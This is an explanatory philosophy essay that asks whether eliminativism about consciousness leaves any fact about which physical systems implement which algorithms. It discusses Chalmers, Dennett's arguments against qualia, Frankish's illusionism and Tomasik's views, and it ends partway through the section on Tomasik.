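# Eliminativism about consciousness, and whether it leaves any fact about which systems run which algorithms

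## Consciousness, bridge principles and what "no fact of the matter" means

Eliminativism about consciousness is a family of positions in the philosophy of mind. Irvine and Sprevak (2018), in *Eliminativism about consciousness*, distinguish the claim that consciousness does not exist from the claim that serious science should give up the concept. A person can hold one without the other. The physicist Ernst Mach thought atoms were unreal but wanted physicists to keep talking about them because it helped with predictions. The denial that consciousness exists bears on whether there is any fact about which physical systems run which algorithms. An algorithm is a step-by-step procedure, like those spelled out in computer programs. Some philosophers think that a system feels pain because it runs the right algorithm, so on their view nobody can say which systems feel pain without also saying which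 systems run which algorithms.

Suppose a living brain is receiving the nerve signals that a burn would send, a computer is simulating that brain neuron by neuron with the same signals as input, and a rock is warming in the sun. Most people would say that the brain feels pain and the rock doesn't, and would hesitate over the computer. It is harder to say what makes any of these answers true, because a physicist could describe every particle in all three objects without using the word "pain".

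Consciousness here means the felt side of mental life, such as the hurting in pain as distinct from the flinch or the groan. Philosophers call this phenomenal consciousness. David Chalmers (2002), in *Consciousness and its Place in Nature*, gives the usual definition, on which a being is phenomenally conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. Likewise, a single mental state counts as conscious if being in that state feels some way to whoever has it. His examples include seeing a vivid green and feeling a deep regret. Phenomenal facts, if there are any, are facts about these felt qualities that do not follow by definition from the physical and functional facts. So someone who defines pain as a tendency to wince, complain and pull away believes in facts about pain but not in phenomenal facts.

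That definition of pain is a crude form of functionalism, the view that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of what it does. For a functionalist, as Eric Schwitzgebel explains in *Bare Functionalism Versus Digital Computational Functionalism*, pain is whatever state tissue damage tends to cause and which in turn tends to cause writhing, avoidance and calls to the doctor. The material is irrelevant so long as it can support those causes and effects. Gualtiero Piccinini, in *The Mind as Neural Software*, takes computationalism to be the view that the functional organisation of the brain is computational, and he points out that neither thesis entails the other. The difference matters for the computer on the table. A functionalist may insist that pain requires a tendency to real screaming and real avoidance, which a box without a body lacks. A computational functionalist drops that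 requirement. For her, the right pattern of computation is enough, whatever the inputs and outputs, so the simulation is in pain if the brain is. People often call this combined view computationalism too, since it holds that the functions that matter are computations. On this view, whether a system is in pain depends on which algorithms it runs.

Neither doctrine removes what Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness. In *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness* (1995), he contrasted it with the "easy" problems, such as how a brain discriminates stimuli, gains access to its own states and reports on them. The easy problems may take a century or two to solve, but a solution would clearly consist in finding the mechanism that performs the function. Experience seems to resist this kind of explanation. Someone who accepts that DNA stores and transmits hereditary information, but complains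 that nobody has explained how it is a gene, has misunderstood the word, because being a gene consists in doing that job. By contrast, it does not seem to be a misunderstanding to accept a full account of how the brain sorts and reports information and still ask why any of this comes with experience. Chalmers concluded that there is a gap between functions and experience that even a complete account of the functions does not bridge.

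Physicalists, who hold that everything is physical, disagree about whether the gap is real. Those whom Chalmers classifies as type-A physicalists say that no gap remains on reflection, because explaining the functions leaves nothing about consciousness to explain. In Frank Jackson's thought experiment, the neuroscientist Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. On the type-A view, she learns no new fact when she first sees red, and gains at most an ability. Some type-A physicalists say that consciousness exists and is a matter of function, while others, the eliminativists, say that it does not exist. Chalmers regards this difference as one of wording, since both groups agree that people have the capacities for access, report and control, and are not conscious in any further sense. He objects that both groups deny something obvious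 and need exceptionally strong arguments for doing so, which he thinks they have not produced. Ned Block's *The Harder Problem of Consciousness* (2002) makes a similar distinction between "deflationism", which analyses consciousness from the armchair in nonphenomenal terms, and "phenomenal realism", which rejects any such analysis and holds that consciousness is real.

Type-B physicalists accept that there is a gap in our understanding of how consciousness relates to the physical, but deny that it reflects a gap in the world. On their view, Mary comes to know in a new way a physical fact she already knew. Pain is some physical or functional state, much as water is H2O, an identity that took empirical work to discover. Chalmers replies that the comparison with water fails. Given a complete physical description of the world, an ideal reasoner could work out where the water is by identifying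 the stuff that fills the lakes and behaves as water does. On the type-B view, she could not work out where the pain is in the same way. The identity between pain and its physical basis would have to enter the theory as a primitive principle, with the standing of a basic law in physics. A type-B physicalist therefore needs a rule connecting the physical with the felt that cannot be derived from physics.

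### Two steps from physics to pain

The bridge problem is to state which physical systems have which experiences, and by what rule. For a computational functionalist, the bridge has two steps, one from a physical system to the algorithm it runs and another from the algorithm to an experience. Chalmers has used the image of a bridge for both. His 1995 paper concerns the step from functions to experience. *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, which he wrote in 1993 and released for publication in 2012, concerns implementation, the relation that connects physical objects to the abstract theory of computation. In his account, a system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure.

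An algorithm has abstract states such as 0 and 1, while a physical object has temperatures, voltages and positions. Connecting them requires a mapping, a rule that assigns computational states to physical ones. A mapping can be very easy to find, as a worked example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* shows. As the sun warms a rock, its temperature passes through T, T+1, T+2 and T+3. A very simple device flips between two states at every tick, giving the sequence 0, 1, 0, 1. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock has gone through the same sequence as the device. So if any mapping is good enough, the rock has been running the device's program.

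Most people will feel that something is wrong with this mapping, perhaps because being at T did not cause the rock to move to T+1. The sun heated it, and in the evening a rock at T would have cooled instead. An account of implementation that requires each physical state to cause the next excludes the rock for this reason, but that requirement needs a defence. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that with enough freedom in the mapping, nearly any object implements nearly any algorithm, including the one in the brain. If they are right, a computational functionalist must either grant that the rock is in pain or find a principled reason to reject its mapping. Piccinini also worries that if brain states are computational only because everything is computational under some description, we learn nothing specific about minds from the thesis that the mind is a computation.

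The hard case for the second step, from algorithm to experience, is the zombie, a creature physically identical to a conscious person but with no experience at all. Few people think zombies exist, but philosophers dispute whether the idea is coherent. Zombies make no trouble for the first step. A zombie has the same physical states as its conscious twin, in the same causal order, so any mapping that fits one fits the other, and the zombie runs every algorithm the person runs. If the idea is coherent, then even a complete and undisputed list of the algorithms running in a system does not entail that the system feels anything, and some further principle has to connect the two. The zombie problem is therefore independent of the rock problem, which concerns implementation, and solving either one would leave the other unsolved.

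A type-A physicalist rejects the possibility of zombies by denying that there is anything for them to lack. The second step is then only a decision about which functions or algorithms the word "pain" should cover. This can be difficult, because animals and machines can learn to avoid a stimulus, attend to it or report it without doing all three. But once the functions are known, no further fact about feeling could show the decision to be wrong. Any fact about the computer or the rock must therefore come from the first step.

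### Four claims behind one phrase

People start saying that there is "no fact of the matter" when they ask whether the first step provides any fact at all. The philosopher Peter Carruthers says this about animals in *The Negative Semantic Argument* (The Brains Blog, 2020). He argues that our concepts of phenomenal states pick out states with an intricate causal role, which includes availability for verbal report and reflective thought. Other creatures have some parts of this role, at least in a nascent form, and lack others entirely. In the follow-up on the same blog, *The Positive Semantic Argument*, he considers whether we could settle the matter by asking how a monkey would classify its own states if it could reflect on them. He replies that this question is about some other mind, and that nothing in the monkey's actual mind settles it. David Villena, reviewing Carruthers's book *Human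 and Animal Minds*, reports the thesis correctly but then says there is "no empirical way to decide this question", which is a weaker claim. Victor Machado Barcellos, in *Why We Must Care About Animal Consciousness*, calls the position nihilism, which sounds like a stronger claim. The phrase can express at least four different claims, which have different consequences for the sentence "this system runs algorithm A".

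In the mildest case, we are merely ignorant. Suppose a sealed chip sorts lists of numbers, but its makers are dead and its diagrams are lost, so nobody knows which sorting method it uses. There is still a fact about which method it uses, and a good microscope might reveal it. The fact would remain even if no instrument could ever reveal it, just as either somebody ate lunch on a particular boulder on a particular day ten thousand years ago or nobody did, though all the evidence is gone. Irvine and Sprevak distinguish the agnostic, who says that we are in no position to know whether a thing exists, from the eliminativist, who says that it does not. An argument that we could never find out which algorithm a brain runs is an argument for agnosticism, and a realist can accept all of it.

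Indeterminacy is the lack of a fact in some cases only. A virus, for example, carries genes and evolves, but it has no metabolism of its own and cannot multiply outside a host cell. A biologist could know the position of every atom in it and still find it an open question whether it is alive, because the word "alive" is not precise enough to settle the case. Settling it would take a sharper definition rather than more research. Brian Tomasik, who writes on the ethics of suffering at Reducing Suffering, likens consciousness to life in this respect and concludes that its boundary is "up to us to define". Even so, a dog is alive and a pebble is not on any definition that a biologist would consider. Carruthers's claim about animals is the closest to indeterminacy in this sense, since it concerns creatures that have part of the causal role. An algorithm could have borderline cases too. If a worn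 chip skips a step once in every thousand runs, there may be no answer to whether it still runs the program, even though a new chip clearly does.

Relativism goes further in one respect, because it affects every case and not only borderline ones. A passenger asleep on a train is at rest relative to her seat and moving at a hundred kilometres an hour relative to the track, so "she is moving" is neither true nor false until someone specifies a frame of reference. Once the frame is specified, the sentence is factual, and a person can be wrong about her speed relative to the track. A claim can therefore be relative without being subjective. Not everything about the train's motion is relative in this way, since observers in steady motion past one another disagree about the passenger's speed but agree about whether the train is braking. A relativist about implementation thinks that "S runs A" is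 incomplete in the same way as "she is moving", and that the complete claim is "S runs A under mapping M". The rock runs the flipping program under the mapping given above, but not under a mapping on which all four temperatures count as 0, and anyone can check both statements. The comparison with motion may fail because no frame is better than another for describing steady motion, whereas it is disputed whether some mappings are better than others.

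An object can objectively implement more than one computation. Chalmers observes that the machine on his desk implements many computations at once, including a text editor and a clock, and that there is no canonical answer to what "the" computation of an object is. He allows that implementation is "interest-relative" to this very limited extent, but he maintains that whether the machine implements a given computation is entirely objective. Similarly, a man can be both a father and a dentist, even though our interests determine which of these we mention.

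Anti-realism about implementation is the view that no fact about which algorithms a system runs holds independently of an interpretation. Relativism is one form of anti-realism, which replaces the absolute fact with a relative one. A bare anti-realist replaces it with nothing. She can agree that under mapping M the temperatures of the rock line up with the states of the device, since that is arithmetic. But she denies that this is what people assert when they say that something runs a program. She thinks they are adopting a convenient way of talking and describing nothing further. Similarly, hikers might use a flat boulder for their meals, and we could know everything relevant about it and still ask whether it is a table. A relativist will say that it is a table by the standard of use but not by the standard of manufacture. Someone who thinks "table" is vague will say that the boulder is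 a borderline case, while the tables in people's kitchens are clear ones. The bare anti-realist will say that there is only the boulder, the plates and our habit of sorting things. This is not a silly view of tables, since so little depends on the answer. Even so, physical facts constrain how we sort things, because plates stay on a flat boulder and slide off a steep one whatever anybody calls it.

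The original claim, that phenomenal consciousness does not exist, is not one of these four claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* contrasts demons with weeds. Demons do not exist, so "a demon caused his seizure" is false. Weeds are real plants, though the category reflects gardeners' preferences and has no place in botany. If phenomenal pain is like a demon, then "the rock is in phenomenal pain" and "the brain is in phenomenal pain" are both false, so neither lacks a truth value. Whether "runs algorithm A" is more like "demon", "weed", "alive" or "moving" is a separate question.

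Suppose there are no phenomenal facts, and let S be any physical system and A any algorithm. The claim "S runs A" might be true or false before anyone has chosen a mapping, though we may not know which. It might be true or false in the clear cases and neither in the rest. It might be true or false only under a mapping, or it might never be a statement of fact at all.

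## What Dennett denies about consciousness

Daniel Dennett (1942–2024), an American philosopher at Tufts University, argued for decades that there are no phenomenal facts. In *Quining Qualia*, Dennett (1988) granted that conscious experience is real and has properties, though critics often took him to be saying that nobody is conscious. When milk tastes one way to you rather than another, some property of what is happening in you makes it so. He denied that any such property is a quale (plural qualia), the philosophers' word for the felt quality of an experience, such as the particular look of a glass of milk at sunset. The verb "to quine" comes from his satirical dictionary, where it means to deny resolutely the existence or importance of something real or significant.

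On the traditional view that Dennett attacked, qualia have four special properties. They are ineffable, because nobody can tell another person exactly what an experience is like. They are intrinsic, meaning roughly that they belong to the experience itself and do not consist in its relations to other things, such as its causes and effects. They are private, so no outside test can detect them and nobody can compare their own with anyone else's. And the person who has them knows them directly, without inference. Dennett's quick test for belief in qualia is to imagine a machine with chemical sensors that classifies wines better than any human taster and prints out remarks about a velvety Pinot. If you feel sure that the machine still lacks something that the taster enjoys, you believe in qualia.

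### The coffee tasters

Dennett thought the concept of qualia too ill-formed for formal proofs, so he used fifteen thought experiments, which he called intuition pumps. The best known concerns Chase and Sanborn, whose job at Maxwell House is to keep the taste of its coffee constant. Both men loved the coffee when they joined about six years ago, and neither likes it now. Chase says that it tastes the same as ever, but that he has become a more sophisticated drinker and no longer likes that taste. Sanborn says that his standards haven't changed, but that his taste buds or some later part of his perceptual machinery has, so the coffee no longer gives him the taste he loved. A believer in qualia will say that Chase's quale has stayed the same while his reaction to it has changed, and that the reverse has happened to Sanborn.

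Either man could be wrong. Chase's qualia may have changed too slowly for him to notice, while his standards stayed the same. Sanborn's standards may have changed, and he may remember the old coffee as better than it was, much as people remember a childhood desk as bigger than it was. Or each man's qualia and standards may both have changed a little. Dennett knew of no philosopher at the time who would insist that both men must be right, since their claims depend on memory.

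Tests would help in the extreme cases. If Chase cannot recognise a coffee in blind tastings a few minutes apart, there is little reason to trust his claim to recognise a taste from six years ago. If a neurologist found a fault close to Sanborn's taste buds, that would support Sanborn. But what a taster says and does depends on his judgement, which on the traditional picture is the joint product of the quale and his reaction to it. When both have shifted slightly, a behavioural test shows only their combined effect.

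Dennett argues that even a complete neuroscience could not settle which quale Chase has. He imagines that surgeons cross the connections from Chase's taste buds, so that sugar tastes salty to him. Chase then adapts until he calls sugar sweet again and passes every test as he did before the operation. Suppose physiologists trace the adaptation to the process that compares present tastes with remembered ones. Sugar may still give Chase the wrong quale, which he doesn't notice because his memories have changed to match. Or the comparison may take place before the quale arises, so that the adjustment has restored the original quale. The physiological findings fit both accounts, and Chase cannot choose between them either, because he would think and say the same things in both cases.

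So if a quale is distinct from a person's reaction to it, people do not know directly whether their qualia have changed. Someone else may know better than Chase whether his have, just as a stranger with a thermometer may know better than a man who feels feverish whether he has a fever.

Chase could stop separating the taste from his reaction to it. His wife tells him that the dislike itself changes the experience. An experienced beer drinker might agree with her, because he would never have had to acquire the taste if his first sip had tasted the way his latest one did. On this view, the taste depends partly on how the drinker reacts to it, so it is no longer intrinsic. Dennett thinks most people have never chosen between these two ideas of a taste. He takes their hesitation when forced to choose as a sign that the everyday notion was confused from the start.

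Dennett keeps weaker versions of the other two properties, ineffability and privacy. A birdwatcher who has read that an osprey gives short, sharp, cheeping whistles still learns something on first hearing one, and finds that she cannot put it into words. Dennett compares this with a spy trick in which two agents each carry half of a torn Jell-O box. The torn edge is so intricate that the only practical way to specify its shape is to produce the other half. An experience is hard to describe, he says, because it carries so much information about what the person is perceiving. Training can extend what a person is able to describe. Someone who has learned to pick out the overtone in a plucked guitar string can describe parts of a sound that once struck her as simple. Experience is private only in the sense that people's senses differ, and ordinary testing can reveal how.

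A defender of qualia can answer that Chase's trouble is only with comparisons over time. He may not know whether today's taste matches one from six years ago, but surely he knows how the coffee tastes to him now. Dennett expected this reply and asked what follows from such knowledge. He saw no point in claiming to have it if it sheds no light on anything that Chase and Sanborn disagree about. This is more a challenge than a refutation, because Chase could still know how the coffee tastes to him now even if nothing useful followed from it.

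According to Irvine and Sprevak, many contemporary philosophers respond to Dennett's 1988 argument in a different way. They drop the four properties and claim only that experiences have a felt character, a thinner notion called "diet qualia". Irvine and Sprevak judge that the 1988 argument does not affect diet qualia, but Dennett meant to deny those too. In a passage they quote from *Consciousness Explained* (1991), he lists "raw feels", "phenomenal qualities" and several other names for the supposed properties, and says he is denying "that there are any such properties".

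Dennett still accepts relational properties, such as the power of an inner state to make a person recognise a taste or reach for another cup. He could have called these "qualia", just as a biologist could call DNA "élan vital", the old name for a supposed life force, but he thought either choice would only spread confusion. In a note to the paper, he calls his position a form of eliminative materialism, but adds that the choice between eliminating a thing and identifying it with something physical is often a matter of tactics. This is close to Chalmers's remark that eliminativists and other type-A physicalists differ mainly in wording.

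### Two coloured spots

In *Consciousness Explained* Dennett replaced the picture of an inner show with his Multiple Drafts model. He and the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne also defended the model in *Time and the Observer* (1992), where they applied it to an experiment on apparent motion. When two small spots a few degrees apart light up briefly in quick succession, people see a single spot move from one place to the other. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the spots had different colours, and Kolers and Michael von Grünau tested this in 1976. With a red spot followed by a green one, subjects reported a moving spot that started red and abruptly turned green about halfway across, and they could use a pointer to show where it had changed. The effect is known as colour phi.

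The green spot lit up 200 milliseconds after the red one. Until its light reached the eye, the brain could not have registered its colour, or even that a second spot was coming. Yet subjects say they saw a single spot move and turn green on the way.

Dennett and Kinsbourne name two explanations after ways of falsifying history. The Stalinesque account is named for Stalin's show trials, in which the court presented the public with evidence fabricated beforehand. On this account, the brain delays the experience of the red spot until it has registered the green one and added motion between them, and only then does the subject become conscious of the sequence. She accurately remembers what she experienced, but the motion in that experience never happened. The Orwellian account is named for the officials in *1984* who rewrite the archives. On this account, the subject consciously sees a still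 red spot and then a still green one, and a fraction of a second later a false memory of motion replaces both.

A reaction test would not settle the dispute between the Orwellian and Stalinesque theorists. If experimenters asked subjects to press a button as soon as they experienced a red spot, Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people would press about as fast when a green spot followed as when none did, and too fast for consciousness of the red spot to have been delayed by 200 milliseconds. This would seem to support the Orwellian, but the Stalinesque theorist can say that the subject's finger responded to the red spot before she was conscious of it, as people often respond to things they are unaware of. The two theorists can agree on everything the subject says, does and remembers, and on where in the brain the false content enters. They disagree only about whether it enters before or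 after the moment of consciousness, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "a difference that makes no difference".

Dennett and Marcel Kinsbourne deny that there is a single moment at which a perception becomes conscious. They use the name "Cartesian Theater" for the idea of a place in the brain where everything comes together for an inner observer, after Descartes, who gave the pineal gland a similar role. Real brains have no such place. Different areas register shape, colour and motion at different times, and each result can affect speech, memory and action without first passing through a central area. The brain therefore revises several versions of what happened at once, which Dennett and Kinsbourne call "drafts". Which draft a person reports depends partly on when somebody asks.

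The brain also need not register events in the order in which they seem to happen. Dennett and Kinsbourne imagine a British commander in Calcutta in 1815 who hears first of a battle at New Orleans and only later of the peace treaty that came before it. He can work out the right order from the dates on the letters, without replaying the events in sequence. Likewise, in colour phi, once some process in the brain has concluded that the spot moved and changed colour, that is enough for the subject to have seemed to see the motion, and the brain does not have to fill in the intermediate positions.

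This is already a claim of indeterminacy, since it says that a question about experience has no answer. If a surgeon on Monday could give you a false memory of seeing a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, Dennett and Kinsbourne would readily say that you did not experience her on Sunday. The distinction between what you experienced and what you misremember fails only when the interval between the event and the change to your memory shrinks to a few hundred milliseconds. Anyone who wants a precise moment of consciousness at that scale has to choose one arbitrarily. Events in the brain still have exact times at that scale, and there is a fact about when the visual system registered red, when it registered green, and which content reached the processes that control speech. The argument therefore assumes many facts about what the brain is doing, and someone who doubted that there are any facts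 about how brains process information could not use it in this form.

### Is this verificationism?

Verificationism is the doctrine that a statement is meaningless, or states no fact, unless some possible evidence would count for or against it. Few philosophers accept it today, because a fact, like that of the ancient lunch on the boulder, can outlast all the evidence for it. Dennett's critics suspect him of making the same mistake about experience, by inferring "there is nothing to tell" from "nobody could ever tell". *Dennett's Multiple Drafts Theory of Consciousness* describes his premises as what one would expect from a speculative theory, but his conclusions as radical. One of these conclusions is that the only "fixed facts" about the contents of experience are facts about probes, which are the questions and tests that draw out a report.

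The dispute is often called "first-person operationalism", after the principle that, roughly, a person's experience contains nothing beyond what she can judge is there. *Awareness, mental phenomena, and consciousness*, which tries to combine Dennett's theory with David Rosenthal's, concludes that Dennett would have to abandon the principle and accept that people can be wrong about their own internal states. In *Get Real*, a long reply to his critics, Dennett answered Rosenthal's essay on first-person operationalism and Fred Dretske's essay "Differences That Make no Difference".

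*Time and the Observer* also contains an answer. Dennett and Kinsbourne say that if there were a Cartesian Theater, there would have to be a fact about whether the false content came before or after consciousness, even if no test could ever reveal it. A verificationist would say the opposite. They deny that there is such a fact because the brain has no finish line, so "before" and "after" have nothing to refer to. The lunch on the boulder was an event at a definite place and time, but if a village has no official boundary, there is nothing more to discover about whether a cottage on its outskirts lies inside it.

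In the earlier paper, Dennett uses another case to weaken the feeling that there must always be an answer. People who wear glasses that turn the visual scene upside down adapt remarkably well after several days. One could ask whether such a person's visual field has turned the right way up again or the rest of her mind has turned upside down to match it. Dennett expects most of us to see that this is a bad question, because a visual field has no right way up apart from how its owner is disposed to react. He then asks why colours and tastes should be different.

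These replies work well against a materialist who believes in a precise moment of consciousness and must say what in the brain could mark it, but less well against someone like Chalmers, who holds that experience is a further fact beyond the brain's functions. He can say that an experience of a still red spot either occurred or did not, whether or not anything functional depends on it. To answer him, Dennett needs the general claim that there are no such further facts, and he cannot use colour phi to prove that claim without assuming it. Some critics also dispute the science, arguing that Dennett and Kinsbourne misdescribe metacontrast, a related effect in which a second flash hides the first, and that a fuller description favours the Stalinesque account.

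### What the reports are evidence of

Dennett needed people's reports of their experience, since without them there would be no colour phi to explain. His method is heterophenomenology, the study of another person's experience from the outside. An experimenter records the sounds a subject makes and the buttons she presses, then interprets these as assertions. This requires what Dennett calls the intentional stance, which means treating her as someone with beliefs and purposes. Together the assertions describe a world as it seems to her, in which a spot turned green halfway across the screen. The experimenter accepts this as an account of how things seem to her, but leaves open what in her brain or anywhere else corresponds to it.

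Dennett compares his method to an anthropologist's study of people who believe in a forest god called Feenoman. The believers are the best source on what Feenoman looks like and what he has done, but he may not exist, and the stories may have some quite different cause. Dennett likewise gives the subject the last word on how things seem to her, but not on what is going on in her head. *Who's On First?*, his later defence of the method, attributes much of the quarrel over it to people talking past each other, partly because of his own earlier presentation. Williams and Barwich allow that there is some truth in the standard complaint that he overrides obvious first-person intuitions for the sake of his naturalism. He did deny that such intuitions have any privileged status. But believers in qualia can collect the same reports in the same way. They disagree with his claim that the reports, and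 the dispositions behind them, are all that a theory of consciousness has to explain.

Dennett borrowed the idea of a "user illusion" from computing to describe how things seem from the inside. Someone who drags a document into a folder on a screen controls the machine effectively, though nothing inside it looks like a folder or moves across a desk. On his view, the items we find when we introspect are like these icons. They are simplified stand-ins for events in the brain, and they help us manage ourselves, but we learn little from them about how the brain works. The comparison is imperfect because a computer has a user sitting in front of it, while Dennett insisted that the brain has no inner user, only many unconscious subsystems with limited access to one another. The illusion, he held, consists in what the whole person ends up believing and saying.

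### Frankish and the illusion problem

The British philosopher Keith Frankish developed these ideas into a general position called illusionism. His *Illusionism as a Theory of Consciousness* (2016) compares phenomenal consciousness to psychokinesis, the supposed power to move things by thought. If a man seems to bend spoons with his mind, we could revise physics to make room for his power, argue that the power is real but works by a known force such as electromagnetism, or suspect a trick and try to find out how he does it. Frankish recommends taking the third approach to consciousness. He says introspection gives us a partial and distorted view of our sensory states, and presents complicated physical properties as simple felt ones.

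Frankish calls this strong illusionism. The weak version, which many physicalists hold, says that felt qualities exist but only seem to be ineffable, intrinsic and private. Frankish thinks the weak version is unstable, and his reason is also a reply to defenders of diet qualia. He introduces the term "quasi-phenomenal property" for a physical property that introspection typically misrepresents as a felt quality. A weak illusionist has to say what a felt quality is beyond a quasi-phenomenal property, after giving up everything that made felt qualities puzzling. Frankish doubts that anyone can. A realist might reply that felt character is what examples such as the feel of silk have in common, and that it needs no further definition. The illusionist will agree that the examples seem to have something in common but deny that this appearance is accurate.

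One of his arguments for the strong version starts from a point Chalmers accepts, that a zombie would talk about its inner life exactly as we do, and from the same physical causes. If so, we can explain everything we say about felt qualities without supposing that they exist. Usually, when we can fully explain people's belief in something (UFOs, for instance) by causes unrelated to it, we stop treating the belief as evidence for it. Chalmers grants that the argument has force but rejects its conclusion, because he thinks we know about experience in a way that no one knows about UFOs.

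Anyone who denies phenomenal properties must replace the hard problem with what Frankish calls the illusion problem, which is to explain why experiences seem so vividly to have such properties. The explanation can't rely on phenomenal properties, or it would assume what illusionists deny. Frankish does not claim to have solved this problem. In *Illusionism as the Obvious Default Theory of Consciousness* (2016), Dennett argued that researchers should start with illusionism and give it up only if it fails, just as anyone investigating a stage magician should look hard for a trick before believing in magic. Frankish counts Dennett among the view's advocates in *Not Disillusioned*, his reply to commentators.

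### If it seems to hurt

Most people's first objection is that the theory defeats itself. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but anyone to whom it looks bent is having an experience. John Searle wrote that with consciousness "the existence of the appearance is the reality". Galen Strawson similarly argues that nobody could seem to herself to be in pain without already feeling something, and he has called the eliminativist position crazy "in a distinctively philosophical way". A reviewer of Dennett in Inference accepts much of his case, including his treatment of an afterimage of the American flag. The reviewer agrees that a viewer who seems to see the flag's stripes has no stripes in her mind. But he argues that whenever something appears some way, there is something it is like, so if consciousness were an illusion, nothing could appear any way at all.

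The objection depends on what "seems" means. If seeming to be in pain means having an experience that feels like pain, then Searle and Strawson are trivially right. For Frankish, however, a person seems to have a felt quality when her introspective mechanisms represent her as having it, and they can do so even if no such quality is present, just as a sentence can describe a dragon though there are no dragons. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't show that a toothache consists only of such representation, which is what the two sides disagree about.

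Chalmers also argues that phenomenal consciousness is one of the data, not a hypothesis. He says we are directly acquainted with it in a way that leaves no room for error. Frankish replies that to think about a felt quality, remember it or mention it, a person must represent it, and representations can be wrong. So even if acquaintance is infallible, it can't make what the person thinks or says about the quality certain. Chalmers can accept much of this, since he does not claim that acquaintance causes our reports. But he must then also accept that he would have affirmed his acquaintance in the same words without having it.

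Frankish (2025), in *Consciousness is not what it seems*, develops the account of seeming in more detail. He starts from Dennett's idea that information becomes conscious by becoming famous in the brain. Most stimuli have little effect, but a few set off reactions throughout the brain and body, in memory, emotion, speech, decision-making and even heartbeat. On this view, the experience of yellow is the whole pattern of reactions that yellow things typically set off, and nothing more is needed. If you stare at a deep purplish-blue patch for a minute and then look at a white wall, the wall will seem yellow even if you know it is white. For Frankish, its seeming yellow consists in its setting off much of the same pattern.

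Frankish then applies the same account to qualia themselves. The brain tracks its own reactions only in outline, because a person needs to recognise and compare them but doesn't need the details. As a result, she seems to be immediately aware of a simple quality that she can't describe. To be under the illusion of qualia is to react as someone directly acquainted with qualia would react, which includes firmly believing in them, so the illusion doesn't itself require qualia. To explain why we trust people about how things seem to them, Frankish imagines a fire alarm that plays a recording of someone shouting that the fire alarm is going off. The message can't be false, because playing it is part of the alarm's going off. Similarly, sincerely saying that the wall seems yellow is part of the yellow reaction.

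Realists remain unpersuaded. In *Phenomenal Consciousness*, an online exchange with Frankish, his opponent maintains that qualities really exist in experience, as the way the world appears to us, even if nobody yet understands how brain processes produce them. People's reports and reactions can't settle the dispute, since Frankish's theory predicts the same ones as realism. The illusionist's best hope is to explain why we find qualia so hard to doubt, in enough detail that people no longer feel something is missing. So far illusionists have only an outline of this explanation, with a large gap where it should say what makes a brain state represent a felt quality if no felt qualities exist. Frankish suggests that the content of such a state may depend on its role in mental processing, including its links to other concepts, to sensory states and to behaviour. If he is right, whether anything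 seems painful to a creature depends on how its states interact, so there is a fact about the seeming only if there is a fact about those interactions.

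## What Tomasik denies about consciousness

Brian Tomasik took up the subject because he wants to reduce suffering, so he needs some view about which animals and machines can suffer. When he published *Do bugs feel pain?* in April 2009, he still assumed that a creature either is conscious or isn't. In an essay at Reducing Suffering, parts of which date from 2016 or later, he recalls that he would once have been about 95 per cent sure that another person could feel conscious pain, 90 per cent sure about cats, 70 per cent sure about fish, and less sure about insects. In the autumn of 2009, after many conversations with his friend Carl Shulman, he came to think that there was no hidden fact to which he could assign such probabilities.

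He explains this view most fully in *The Eliminativist Approach to Consciousness*, an essay on the website of the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing large-scale suffering. He wrote the first version in August 2014 and last revised it in January 2018. He added later thoughts without rewriting the earlier ones, so his wording changes partway through.

### Three descriptions of one world

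Tomasik has called his position reductionism, eliminativism and a kind of panpsychism, the view that mind is present throughout nature. As a reductionist, he says that consciousness is certain algorithms, which physical processes perform to varying degrees. As an eliminativist, he recommends that we stop sorting things into conscious and unconscious and look at what each physical system can do. As a panpsychist, he says that consciousness is intrinsic to computation and has a different flavour in each computing system. He holds that these are the same view of the world, expressed in different words and imagery.

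He supports this with a comparison to élan vital, the supposed life force. Someone who knows how cells work could say that élan vital is real and consists in the properties that define life. She could instead drop the idea as too imprecise to be useful, or say that everything has a trace of it, since even atoms respond to stimuli and move towards equilibrium. Whichever she chose, she would expect to see the same things under a microscope.

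Tomasik treats reductionism, eliminativism and panpsychism as equivalent descriptions, and Chalmers agrees about the first two. Panpsychism is harder to fit in, because most panpsychists think that experience belongs to the inner nature of matter and that physics leaves it out. Tomasik calls his own panpsychism a poetic way of expressing type-A physicalism, and says that what it ascribes to computation could not conceivably be missing. So the three descriptions are equivalent as he defines them, but not as the terms are usually used.

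We can test the equivalence by asking what each description leaves us to find out about a bee. A reductionist, an eliminativist and a panpsychist of Tomasik's sort would all want to know how the bee's brain processes a burn and whether the burn changes what the bee does next. None of them would expect to discover later whether the processing feels like anything. The reductionist might still ask whether the processing is enough to count as consciousness, and the panpsychist might ask how closely it resembles ours, but both would be asking how to apply a word to facts they already had.

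How we define "consciousness" can even reverse the answer to whether zombies are conceivable. If the word means a set of functions, zombies are inconceivable, because a creature with all the functions is conscious by definition. If it means an essence beyond the functions, zombies are conceivable, and according to Tomasik we are zombies. These answers don't conflict, because they differ on what a zombie is supposed to lack. A type-B physicalist still has to find out which processes are experiences, however the word is defined. She must also think there is a true answer about where one mind ends and another begins, which Tomasik leaves to moral judgement.

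Tomasik accepts that the wording may affect what people care about. It also matters to the question of which algorithms a system runs, because his reductionist and panpsychist descriptions mention algorithms and computation, while his eliminativist one mentions physical systems. If there were no fact about which algorithms a brain runs, he would have to restate the first two descriptions, but he could still describe cells and ions.

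The comparison with élan vital shows how three descriptions could agree, but it doesn't show that consciousness can be explained the way life was. Vitalists doubted that mechanism alone could make a thing grow and reproduce, and their doubt faded as biologists explained how it does. The hard problem is supposed to remain even after that kind of explanation. Tomasik's separate argument against people who believe in the hard problem concerns where their belief comes from.

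### From a poor concept to a denial

In the 2014 part of his essay, Tomasik writes that his eliminativism "does not say that consciousness doesn't exist". He thinks the word is unhelpful, and that for humans we could often replace it with something like "globally available", meaning that information has reached the brain's centres for thought, speech, action and memory. For him, consciousness is a fiction only in the way that nations and tables are, as a construction that helps people organise what they see.

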